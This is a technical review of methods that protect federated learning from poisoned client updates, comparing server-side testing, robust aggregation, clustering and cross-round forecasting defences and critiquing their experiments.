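In tests with 50 clients, of which 2% to 20% were malicious, *FedNIA* gave better overall results than plain averaging and than methods that clip updates or add noise to them. The attacks included backdoors triggered by a small pixel pattern, which the server's noise inputs didn't contain.

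The evidence on honest clients is much weaker. Hallaji and colleagues drew each client's examples at random from a shuffled dataset, although they describe the data as highly imbalanced between clients. With Fashion-MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, each of the 50 clients would get 1,200, split almost evenly among the ten classes, usually with 110 to 130 from each. They also give no false positive rates.

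Attackers' errors also weaken the threshold by raising both $\bar e$ and $\sigma$. Suppose all honest clients have the same low error and all attackers the same high one. If a share $p$ of the clients is malicious, the attackers exceed the threshold only if $\lambda < \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. With 20% malicious clients, $\lambda$ must be below 2, and with 40% it must be below about 1.2. A $\lambda$ that low would reject many honest clients in a round without attackers.

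### The same test at the server and on clients

None of these experiments shows whether the server or the clients are better at testing models, because each method uses a different test. Andreina and colleagues ran the *BaFFLe* test, which looks for sudden changes in a model's error rates, in three arrangements. In the first, the server alone tested each new global model, using its own data. In the second, ten clients voted, with a quorum of five. In the third, the server added its vote to theirs.

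The server held 1% to 10% of the CIFAR-10 data and 0.1% to 1% of the data in FEMNIST, the set of handwritten characters with 3,550 clients. The table shows the share of clean models that each arrangement wrongly rejected with a look-back of 20 models.

| Dataset | Server's share of the data | Server alone | Ten clients | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 11.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 19.3% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
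| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| FEMNIST | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST | 0.1% | 17.9% | 0% | 0% |

No arrangement missed a poisoned model in these runs, so the clients' advantage was entirely in false positives.

The size of the server's sample explains part of this. On FEMNIST, the server's false positive rate rose from zero to 17.9% as its sample shrank from about 7,300 characters to about 730. But the average client had only around 200 characters, and ten clients together made no mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the server had at least as many pictures as an average client, and about eleven times as many with a 10% share, but more data didn't consistently reduce its false positives there.

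The other part of the explanation is that nobody could outvote the server. Any single validator will sometimes reject a clean model because of ordinary variation between rounds. If each of ten clients wrongly rejected 15% of clean models, independently of the others, five or more would reject the same clean model only 1% of the time. The actual rate on CIFAR-10 was 2% to 3%, perhaps because clients that test the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

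Voting can also miss real attacks. With a look-back of 30 models on CIFAR-10, the clients missed 60%, 40% and 20% of the poisoned models in the three data splits, while the server missed none in the first two and 40% in the third. Andreina and colleagues varied the clients' quorum but kept the server's threshold fixed. A stricter threshold might have reduced the server's false positives, at the risk of more misses.

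The clients did better than the server against the attacker who adjusted each backdoored model to pass the test. The server missed a third of these models in two of the three data splits, while the clients missed 11% in only one split. To get past the server, a model had to pass on only one additional dataset, but to get past the clients, it had to pass with at least six of the ten. When the server and clients both voted, no poisoned model got through.

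All these rates come from small experiments. Andreina and colleagues ran each setting five times, with three poisoned models per run. Even if a test catches all 15 attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The CIFAR-10 experiment had just 100 clients with mildly heterogeneous data (a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.9$). Only one client was malicious, so dishonest validators could not have decided a vote.

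In this comparison, the server tested the finished global model on its own examples and never compared the clients' updates with one another. The results therefore favour testing by clients over the same test run by a server with a small dataset, but they can't show whether statistical detection at the server would do better than either kind of testing.

### Where the server's data could come from

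Collecting the data is fairly cheap if 100 examples are enough. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label them and report that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction. Making the data representative is harder, because a company's employees may not write like its users and may speak few of their languages. Someone inside the company could also poison the dataset, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that *FLTrust* may then fail.

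To test the effect of skewed data, they drew a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class. The table shows the resulting error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Share of root data from one class | No attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (even) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

When 60% of the root data comes from one class, an operator could easily overlook the skew because it has almost no visible effect until someone attacks. At 80%, the server has only about two pictures of each of the other nine classes, and training fails even without an attacker. The server's update then mostly trains the model to recognise one class, and honest updates that train it to recognise others get little weight. The effect of skew varied across the other datasets. For handwritten digits, the error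 rate at 80% was only 5% to 11% without an attack, but the optimised attack still raised it to 90%.

Public datasets spare the server's operator from collecting data, but they don't suit every task. Raza and colleagues advise against their method where new kinds of data keep appearing, such as rare diseases, fast-changing viruses or new ways of breaking into computer networks. A detector trained on last year's public data could mistake a hospital's update for a poisoned one because it reflects the first cases of a new disease.

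A recent attempt to stretch a small sample is Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*. The server holds 1% of the original training data and generates synthetic records equal to another 4%. It uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that learns the distribution of each column in a table and the correlations between columns, and then draws new rows with the same properties. The server trains a reference model on these data and gives each client the trust score

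$$T_k = \max(c_k, 0)\,e^{-\tau F_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's, as in *FLTrust*. $F_k$ measures unfairness between two groups, such as men and women. It is the difference between the groups in the share of true positive cases that the client's model recognises. With $\tau = 5$, a difference of 10 percentage points reduces the trust score by 39%, and a difference of 40 points reduces it by 86%. The server averages the updates whose scores exceed a threshold and discards the others.

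The fairness term addresses a problem that an accuracy test would miss. On Adult, an income-prediction dataset, *FLTrust* reached 82.4% accuracy without any attack, close to the 83.1% of plain averaging. But its true positive rates for men and women differed by 27 percentage points, compared with 2 points for plain averaging. *GuardFed* reached 83.7% accuracy with a 2-point difference. In a test with heterogeneous clients, where some attackers sent harmful updates and others falsified the gender in their data, *GuardFed* kept the difference below 2 points, compared with 22 points for *FLTrust*.

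However, the clients in these experiments were not very heterogeneous. Li and colleagues call a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 5$ highly non-IID, but other researchers use values around 0.5 for severe heterogeneity. Li and colleagues also took the server's real records from the same dataset as the clients' and did not test a skewed sample. A copula reproduces the proportions and correlations of the records it learns from, so synthetic records can't add a group of patients or users that the server's sample lacks.

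## Comparing the updates of a single round

A server without test data can still compare a round's updates with one another. The choice of statistic determines whether a poisoned update stands out, and one common statistic fails even against a crude attack.

### One parameter and ten clients

Suppose ten clients update a single parameter. Nine honest clients send 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.05, 1.05 and 1.1, and an attacker sends −9. The honest values add up to 9, so the mean of all ten is 0 and the parameter doesn't move.

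The usual test for outliers is the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean:

$$z_k = \frac{|x_k - \bar x|}{s}.$$

A typical rule flags values with a z-score above 3. Here the standard deviation $s$ is 3.0005, so the attacker's z-score is 9/3.0005, or 2.9995, and the rule misses the attack. Even an attacker who sent minus nine million would pass, because a bigger attack also raises the standard deviation, just as it raises *FedNIA*'s threshold. Among $n$ values, no z-score can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 3 for ten clients.

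Medians solve this problem. The median of the ten values is 1.0, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from 1.0, is 0.05. The attacker's value is 10 away from the median, or 200 MADs, while the most extreme honest values are 2 MADs away. Malicious clients can't push either median beyond the range of the honest values as long as they make up less than half of all clients.

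The test limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it. If the server rejects anything more than 3 deviations out, the attacker can still send 0.85. The mean of the accepted values is then 0.985, instead of the 1 that the honest clients alone would have produced.

### Medians and trimmed means of whole updates

The simplest way to extend this to a whole update is to treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules of this kind. Let $\Delta_{k,j}$ be parameter $j$ in the update of client $k$, and let $m$ be the number of clients. The coordinate-wise median is

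$$g_j = \mathrm{median}(\Delta_{1,j}, \ldots, \Delta_{m,j}),$$

and the trimmed mean is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{k \in U_j}\Delta_{k,j},$$

where $U_j$ contains the clients that remain after the server removes the share $\beta$ with the largest values and the share $\beta$ with the smallest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the server in the example drops −9 and 1.1 and gets 0.9875. The share $\beta$ must be at least as large as the share of malicious clients, and below one half.

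For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues proved that the error in the learned model grows roughly as

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious clients and $n$ the number of examples per client. The first term is the attackers' damage, and the second is the ordinary error from having limited data. Leaving constants aside, the two are equal when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt m$, which is 10% for 100 clients. For strongly convex losses, no other rule can improve on this rate. The median has an extra term of $1/n$, which matters little if each client has at least as many examples as there are clients.

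The proofs assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and the formula leaves out the number of parameters $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under weaker assumptions about honest updates, the error of both rules can grow with $\sqrt d$, because small shifts add up across parameters. An attacker who moves each of 10,000 parameters by one standard deviation looks ordinary on each one, but moves the whole update by 100 standard deviations. For the network with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained, $\sqrt d$ is about 1,290.

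### Distances between whole updates

Such a shift is easier to notice if the server measures distances between complete updates. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat one obvious rule, which is to choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest clients send 1, one attacker sends −53 and another sends −5. The first attacker's value pulls the mean of the ten values to −5, which is what the second attacker sent. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server chooses the second attacker's update.

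Their rule, Krum, ignores the most distant updates. If the server expects at most $f$ malicious clients among $n$, it scores each update $\Delta_i$ by its distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N_i$:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i}\|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2 .$$

Krum then uses the update with the lowest score. In the example, $f = 2$ and each update has six neighbours. The honest updates score 0 and the attacker's update of −5 scores 6 × 36 = 216, so the server picks an honest one. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

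Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it can handle three malicious clients among ten. With three, it scores each update by its distances to its five nearest neighbours. At most two of a malicious update's neighbours can come from other malicious clients, so at least three are honest, and the update can score well only by staying close to them.

The proof also requires honest updates to be tightly grouped. Their typical distance from the true gradient, the direction in which the error changes fastest, must be smaller than the gradient's length divided by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For ten clients, the factor is 4.8 with one malicious client and 9.1 with three. With three malicious clients, honest updates may deviate by only about a ninth of the gradient's length, which is strict even when all clients have similar data.

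The server also has to choose $f$ in advance. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum when the server uses an estimate instead of the true number of attackers. The estimate can change which update the server picks. Suppose seven honest clients send 1, two attackers send −26 and a third sends −5. With $f = 3$, the server picks an honest update. With $f = 0$, Krum compares each update with its eight nearest neighbours, which for an honest update include one of the attackers at −26. The honest updates then score 765 and the update at −5 scores 693, so the server picks the lower-scoring update, which came from an attacker.

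Distance measures can also miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose honest updates have 10,000 parameters, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two honest updates are then about 7.1 apart. If an attacker copies the honest pattern but moves one parameter by 2, or 40 standard deviations, the distance rises to only about 7.3. Ordinary differences between clients could easily hide that increase, although a test of the single parameter would reveal the change.

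Bulyan combines both approaches. The server runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to the median (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022, *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*). But its guarantee covers at most 24 malicious clients among 100, compared with 48 for Krum.

### Directions and clusters

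Many detectors compare the directions of updates instead of the distances between them. Like *FLTrust*, they use cosine similarity, but they compare clients' updates with each other instead of with the server's update. The server can then cluster the clients by similarity.

A standard method is k-means with two clusters. It starts with two centres, then repeatedly assigns each client to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its clients until nothing changes. On the ten values above, it would separate −9 from the rest. But it always produces two clusters, even in a round without attackers. On the nine honest values alone, the best split separates three clients from the other six, so a server that always discarded the smaller cluster would lose a third of its honest updates. The server therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a split indicates an attack.

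Auror (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) was an early detector of this kind. It clusters "masked features", the learned values that clients share in place of their data, and uses an error tolerance to decide whether a cluster is malicious. *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (2019) argues that Auror's assumption that these features preserve the distribution of the training data doesn't hold in federated learning.

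*FLAME* (2021) uses clustering as the first of three steps. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models, clusters the models and drops the outliers. It then limits the length of each remaining update. If $e_k$ is the length of client $k$'s update and $S$ is the median length in the round, the server uses

$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{e_k}\right).$$

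An update 50 times as long as the median thus shrinks to a fiftieth of its length. Finally, the server averages the updates and adds random noise in proportion to $S$, which is meant to drown out any poison that passed the filter.

Cosine similarity between updates would not reveal that an attacker had multiplied an update by 50. *FLAME* can detect this because it compares complete models (the old shared model plus the update), and a longer update turns the complete model further from the old model's direction. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, confirmed this in tests where the filter rejected every scaled update.

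The filter depends on an honest majority whose models point in similar directions. Xu and colleagues also tested it against a backdoor attack that kept poisoned updates close to honest ones in length and direction. They simulated 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each round. When the clients' data were evenly distributed, *FLAME* accepted 1.2% of the poisoned updates. When the data were heterogeneous, it accepted 65%, and the backdoor worked on almost all of its inputs. Multi-Krum accepted 1.9% of the poisoned updates with evenly distributed data and 44% with heterogeneous data.

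### When similarity is the warning sign

All these methods treat similarity as a sign of honesty. An attacker who can register many false clients, known as sybils, can exploit this by making them send similar updates. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that two sybils can be enough. Ten honest clients each held pictures of a different handwritten digit, and each sybil held pictures of ones labelled as sevens. With one sybil, the trained model read 36% of ones as sevens. With two, which outnumbered the only honest client that had pictures of ones, it misread 96%, while accuracy on the other digits fell by less than two percentage points.

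FoolsGold reverses the usual assumption that honest updates resemble one another. Honest clients have different data, so their updates should differ, while sybils share a goal and should send updates that are unusually alike. The server computes the cosine similarity between clients' updates, focusing on the parameters that matter most for the model's answers, and reduces the influence of clients that closely resemble one another. Because a single round of training is noisy, the server also compares each client's accumulated updates from past rounds, so FoolsGold isn't purely a single-round test.

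FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority or an estimate of the number of attackers, but it needs at least one honest client with data for each class. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found that, on CIFAR-10, FoolsGold was much more resistant to sybils than plain averaging.

FoolsGold has two obvious gaps. A lone attacker has no similar attacker's updates to expose it, and honest clients with nearly identical data resemble one another and could lose influence. The method therefore works best when honest clients' data differ, which is where Krum and cosine clustering are weakest. Some groups of attackers also differ enough from one another to escape detection. In tests by Xu and colleagues, four malicious clients among 20 planted a backdoor that worked on 99.7% of its inputs despite FoolsGold.

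### Counting unusual parameters

Another approach tests each parameter separately and counts how often a client looks unusual. Cem Çağlayan and Arda Yurdakul of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul introduced such a method in the 2022 conference paper *A Clustering-Based Scoring Mechanism for Malicious Model Detection in Federated Learning*. Boğaziçi University's *Model Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes it as a comparison of the models' coordinates (their individual parameters) that takes little computation. Çağlayan's *Cluster-Based Scoring for Malicious Model Detection in Federated Learning* (2023) explains the method in detail and extends it.

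For each parameter $j$, the server computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across clients. A client's score is the percentage of its parameters that fall inside the range

$$\mu_j - \theta\sigma_j \;\leq\; w_{k,j} \;\leq\; \mu_j + \theta\sigma_j .$$

The server repeats this for ten values of $\theta$ between 0.7 and 1.6, which gives each client ten scores. It then runs k-means on these lists of scores and computes the average difference between the two cluster centres. If this difference exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, the server discards the smaller cluster. Otherwise it keeps all the clients, so the k-means split doesn't remove honest clients in every round without an attack.

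The method uses the mean and standard deviation, which failed in the example with ten clients, but it sets much lower cutoffs. In that example, the attacker was 3 standard deviations from the mean and the honest clients were about a third of a standard deviation from it, so any cutoff between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations separates them.

More attackers make this harder, as they did for *FedNIA*. If a share $p$ of the clients sends the same distant value, those clients are only $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the mean, while the honest clients are $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ away. The table compares these distances with the gaps Çağlayan measured when attackers reversed and scaled their models. The tests with ten clients used a small network, and those with 30 used a larger one.

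| Malicious clients | Honest clients' distance | Attackers' distance | Values of θ that separate them | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.33 | 3.00 | All ten | 92 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.82 | 1.22 | Four | 37 |
| 14 of 30 | 0.94 | 1.07 | One | 17 |

If every parameter behaved this way, the gaps would be 100, 40 and 10, fairly close to the measured ones. Without attackers, the measured gaps were 4 to 5. This behavior explains why the server tries several cutoffs, and why the method needs an honest majority, since at 50% attackers both groups are exactly one standard deviation from the mean.

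Label flipping was harder to detect, especially when clients trained for longer between uploads. With four malicious clients among ten, the gap fell from 18.4 to 8.7 when each client trained three times as long. Çağlayan suggests a threshold of 13 to 15 for this network, so the server would have missed the attack after the longer training. Longer training makes honest clients' models differ more, but phones need it to reduce communication.

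Because the score counts parameters, an attacker can also avoid detection by poisoning only a small part of the model. Çağlayan poisoned selected layers of the larger network, with 14 of 30 clients malicious. The server detected the attack on the dense layers, which hold about half of the parameters, but it missed attacks on smaller layers, and these ruined the model. The server was able to detect them when it scored each layer separately.

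Choosing the threshold $\gamma$ remains a problem. Çağlayan proposes adjusting it automatically according to the model's accuracy on validation data, but then the server needs such data after all. Even with this adjustment, the method missed label flipping in two of the first three rounds. In all of these experiments, the clients' data came from the same distribution.

### A baseline from trusted rounds

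*GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, December 2025) instead compares updates with a baseline from the first few rounds, which it assumes contain no attackers. In these "safe rounds", the server takes each client's gradients for the last layer of the network, computes their cosine similarities and splits the clients into two clusters with k-means. It uses only the larger, denser cluster to update the model and records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within it. The averages of these two values over the safe rounds, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of normal similarity scores.

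In later rounds, the server computes a similarity score $\mathrm{sim}_k$ for each client and accepts the update if

$$\frac{|\mathrm{sim}_k - \mu|}{\sigma} \leq z_\alpha ,$$

where $z_\alpha$ is a fixed cutoff. This is the z-score again, but attackers in the current round can no longer inflate the standard deviation. If the server in the first example had learned its mean and standard deviation from the nine honest values, the attacker would have been 173 standard deviations out instead of just under 3.

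Sameera K. M. and colleagues simulated 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, and made 5% to 25% of all clients malicious. The data were heterogeneous (Dirichlet $\alpha$ = 0.5). They used two network-traffic datasets, CIC-Darknet2020 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and two image datasets, FashionMNIST (clothing) and EMNIST-Digits (handwritten digits). The malicious clients relabelled examples of one class as another. The table shows the percentage of examples from the attacked class that the final model still classified correctly, after five safe rounds.

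| Dataset | Malicious clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, first set | 5% | 36.1 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| Network traffic, first set | 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| Network traffic, second set | 5% | 86.3 | 84.2 | 67.8 | 85.3 | 91.1 |
| Network traffic, second set | 25% | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 5% | 94.5 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
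| FashionMNIST | 25% | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| EMNIST-Digits | 5% | 95.2 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 99.2 |
| EMNIST-Digits | 25% | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

(The paper's text and its results table disagree about which set of network traffic is which.)

*GShield* did best in every row, but its lead varied greatly. The abstract reports an improvement of 43% to 65% for the attacked class, but these are percentage-point differences from the first row alone, where the other methods did unusually badly. On the same dataset with twice as many attackers, the median recognised 80% of the attacked class, more than double its result in the first row. More attackers shouldn't make a defence work better, so chance probably explains part of these differences.

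*GShield* makes a strong assumption by relying on safe rounds. Sameera K. M. and colleagues say that it needs no clean data and no prior knowledge of the attackers, but the server has to know that none are active during those rounds. In the experiments, attacks always began after the safe rounds, whereas a phone that was already infected when training began would send poisoned updates during them. The baseline may also go out of date, because it stays fixed after at most 15 rounds, and honest updates may become more or less alike as training continues for up to 100.

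The experiments covered only label flipping, and the paper leaves backdoors and colluding attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. It also gives no false positive rate, so it is unclear how many honest clients the server rejected for having unusual data.

### One informative layer

*GShield* examines only the last layer of the network. *BNGuard*, which Xu and colleagues built to defend against their own backdoor, examines batch normalisation layers near the input. The backdoor's triggers are pictures from outside the model's normal task, such as handwritten digits shown to a model that classifies animals and vehicles. The malicious clients therefore train on pictures that honest clients never see, which leaves traces in the batch normalisation layers.

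A batch normalisation layer rescales signals to keep training stable. To do so, it keeps a running mean and variance for each channel, which clients upload with the rest of the model. Unusual pictures shift these statistics, most strongly in the first such layer, because later layers increasingly blur the difference.

The server extracts the running means and variances from the first batch normalisation layer of each client's model. It reduces each client's values to four numbers: the mean and variance of the running means, and the mean and variance of the running variances. It clusters the clients by applying k-means to these numbers and averages the updates in the larger cluster. The table shows average results over three experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Four of the 20 clients were malicious.

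| Batch normalisation layers | Honest updates rejected | Poisoned updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Middle | 33.1% | 51.6% |
| Last | 26.5% | 54.9% |
| All | 27.3% | 53.3% |

Using statistics from all layers instead of only the first made detection much worse when clients had different kinds of data. In the two experiments with such clients, the server accepted 85% and 71% of poisoned updates. When clients had similar data, it accepted only 3.8%, almost as good a result as with the first layer alone. Differences between honest clients in the later layers evidently hid the signal from the first. With only the first layer, *BNGuard* kept the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 9%, about what random guessing among ten classes would produce, even at a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1.

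These results depend on how well the check matches the attack. *BNGuard* works only on networks with batch normalisation and needs an honest majority whose pictures have similar basic statistics. Label flipping uses ordinary pictures with wrong labels, so it should barely change the first layer's statistics. The attackers in the experiments knew nothing about the defence. An attacker who knew that the server examined the running statistics could try to replace them in the upload with values from an honestly trained model. *BNGuard* also has no threshold like Çağlayan's $\gamma$ and always discards the smaller cluster, so in a round without attackers it discards only honest clients' updates.

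## Comparing updates across rounds

Methods that compare clients within one round can reject an honest client just because its data are unusual. A server that keeps earlier updates can instead compare each client with its own past. If a phone's user writes in a rare language, the phone's updates look odd next to those of other phones, but probably not next to its own earlier ones. These detectors assume that honest clients' updates change gradually and that attackers' updates are more erratic.

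### Predicting a client's next update

FLDetector, which dates from 2022, has the server forecast each client's next update and measure how wrong the forecast was. It is easiest to describe with gradients. A client's gradient gives the direction and rate at which its error rises as the parameters change, and a client that takes a single training step sends its gradient multiplied by a negative constant. If $g_k^{t-1}$ is the gradient of client $k$ in the previous round, the server predicts

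$$\hat g_k^{\,t} = g_k^{\,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the shared model since then. $H_t$ is the curvature, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For the network with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained, the full curvature matrix would have 2.8 trillion entries. The server therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that approximates the product $H_t(w_t - w_{t-1})$ from recent changes in the model and the gradients.

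Suppose the model has one parameter, $w$. An ordinary client's error is $(w-3)^2$, which is lowest at 3, and an unusual client's error is $(w+5)^2$, which is lowest at −5. The curvature is 2 for both. When $w$ moves from 0 to 1, the ordinary client's gradient goes from −6 to −4 and the unusual client's from 10 to 12. The server predicts each new gradient by adding the curvature times the change in $w$ to the previous gradient, which gives −6 + 2 = −4 and 10 + 2 = 12. Both clients match their predictions, even though −4 and 12 are far apart when compared within the round. An attacker who sent 10 in the previous round and −20 in this one would differ from the prediction by 32.

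The server divides each client's prediction error by the sum of all clients' errors in that round and averages the result over the last $N$ rounds:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=t-N+1}^{t} \frac{\|\hat g_k^{\,r} - g_k^{\,r}\|}{\sum_j \|\hat g_j^{\,r} - g_j^{\,r}\|}.$$

Averaging each client's scores across rounds keeps one noisy round from getting an honest client removed. The server then tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it uses k-means to split the clients into two groups and removes the group with the higher average score.

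In its original tests on three datasets, FLDetector accurately detected clients that used several kinds of model poisoning. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that it often failed to identify malicious clients, and attributes this to the heterogeneity of the clients' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that detectors generally often mistake honest clients for malicious ones, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together.

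One likely cause is that FLDetector uses a single curvature estimate for all clients. If the unusual client's error were $3(w+5)^2$, its curvature would be 6 and its gradient would go from 30 to 36. A server that assumed a curvature of 2 would predict 32 and calculate an error of 4 for an honest client. *FedRecover* (2022), a method for repairing a model after an attack, also estimates clients' updates from stored ones. In tests with one curvature estimate for all clients, the repaired model was sometimes hardly better than random guessing. Repairing a model is more demanding than ranking clients, though, because the errors build up over many estimated rounds.

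Separate curvature estimates wouldn't help against a consistent attacker. A client that trains on mislabelled data in every round may behave exactly like the unusual client in the example, with a steady preference for −5.

### Forecasting all the clients together

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, propose a forecast that covers all clients at once. Their filter, FLANDERS, arranges the models from round $t$ in a matrix $\Theta_t$ with one column per client and one row per parameter. It treats the sequence of matrices as a time series and fits the model

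$$\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B + E_t,$$

where $A$ describes how parameters influence one another from one round to the next, $B$ does the same for clients, and $E_t$ is random noise. The server estimates $A$ and $B$ by fixing one, solving for the other and repeating. It then forecasts the current matrix and scores each client by the squared distance between its forecast column and its actual one. Only the $k$ clients with the lowest scores contribute to the new shared model.

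Before updating $A$ and $B$, the server replaces the columns of rejected clients with their previous models or with the current shared model. Otherwise, a client that sent similar poisoned updates twice in a row would begin to look predictable.

$A$ has one row and one column for every parameter, so including them all is impractical, and the server tracks a random sample of 500 instead. A later version of the work, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, reports that detection remained perfect with as few as 100.

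The main claim for FLANDERS is that it works even when attackers far outnumber honest clients. In the tests, all 100 clients took part in each of 50 rounds, with heterogeneous data (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$). Of the four untargeted attacks tested, one added random noise and the other three crafted harmful updates designed to avoid detection. The table shows the percentage of malicious clients that each method identified. OPT is an attack that searches for the update that pushes the shared model furthest off course.

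| Dataset | FLDetector, 20% malicious | FLANDERS, 20% malicious, OPT | FLANDERS, 20% malicious, other attacks | FLDetector, 80% malicious | FLANDERS, 80% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19–22 | 13 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18–21 | 13 | 100 | 79–80 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19–22 | 58 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19–21 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Although Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, they gave it that number in these tests. They set $k$ to the number of honest clients for both FLANDERS and FLDetector, so the server always removed as many clients as there were attackers. Removing clients at random would therefore identify 20% of the attackers when there were 20 and 80% when there were 80, which is almost exactly what FLDetector achieved. The server also removed one honest client for every attacker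 it missed. Against OPT on MNIST, FLANDERS did worse than chance, and about 17 of the 20 clients it removed were honest.

The result at 80% is still informative because the server could find every attacker only by ranking all the poisoned models above all the honest ones, so some threshold would have separated them. But a real operator would have to find that threshold without knowing the number of attackers. If the operator assumed that 50 of the 100 clients were honest when only 20 were, the server would keep 50 models, at least 30 of them poisoned.

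A hostile majority is also a problem in the first round, when the server has no history. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend using Krum or another robust rule until it has one, but those rules need an honest majority. If 80% of the clients attacked immediately, the forecasts could start from a poisoned record. In their general description of the experiments, Gabrielli and colleagues have attacks begin in round one, but in the run whose accuracy they plot for 80% attackers, the attack began in round three.

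The comparison also put FLDetector at a disadvantage. The simulation chose a new random set of malicious clients in every round, so a client could attack once and then behave honestly. FLDetector averaged its scores over 20 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious in each round, every client would attack in about four of those rounds, and the averages would hardly differ. Redrawing the attackers makes sense if devices can become infected at any time, but it provides little evidence of how FLDetector would handle an attacker who controls the same devices throughout.

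The OPT attack worked better with fewer malicious clients because it adjusted its strength to their number. With 80 malicious clients, it made a large change that was easy to detect. With 20, it made a subtler one, and averaging the models that FLANDERS accepted gave 62% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 63% without any filter.

Gabrielli and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about FLANDERS, ran its forecasting model themselves, and submitted the forecasts in place of trained parameters. The forecasts were predictable but worked badly as a model. Four or five of the 20 clients were malicious (the paper gives both figures). When the attackers knew which parameters the server sampled, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25% with plain averaging alone and 10%, no better than guessing, when FLANDERS filtered the updates first. The filter probably removed honest models and kept the forecasts. When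 the attackers had to guess the sample and chose the last layer, accuracy was 45% without FLANDERS and 43% with it. Keeping the sample secret therefore matters, although Gabrielli and colleagues think it unrealistic that an attacker would know it.

### Tracking trust in each client

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, do without a forecast and compare each client's update only with its previous one. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between client $k$'s latest two updates. If $c$ is negative, the client's trust falls to zero and the server never picks it again. Otherwise, the server computes

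$$d_k = (1 - c) + \|\Delta_k^t - \Delta_k^{t-1}\|$$

and lowers the trust score by $\beta d_k$, where $\beta$ is 0.1. A client whose updates have a similarity of 0.95 and lie 0.05 apart loses 0.01 of trust in a round. One with a similarity of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5 loses 0.1.

To decide which scores are too low, the server then replaces each score with a small bell-shaped curve and adds the curves together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The total is high where many clients have similar scores and low in the gaps between groups. The server takes the low point closest to 1 as its boundary and averages the updates of all clients that score above it. It doesn't need to know how many attackers there are.

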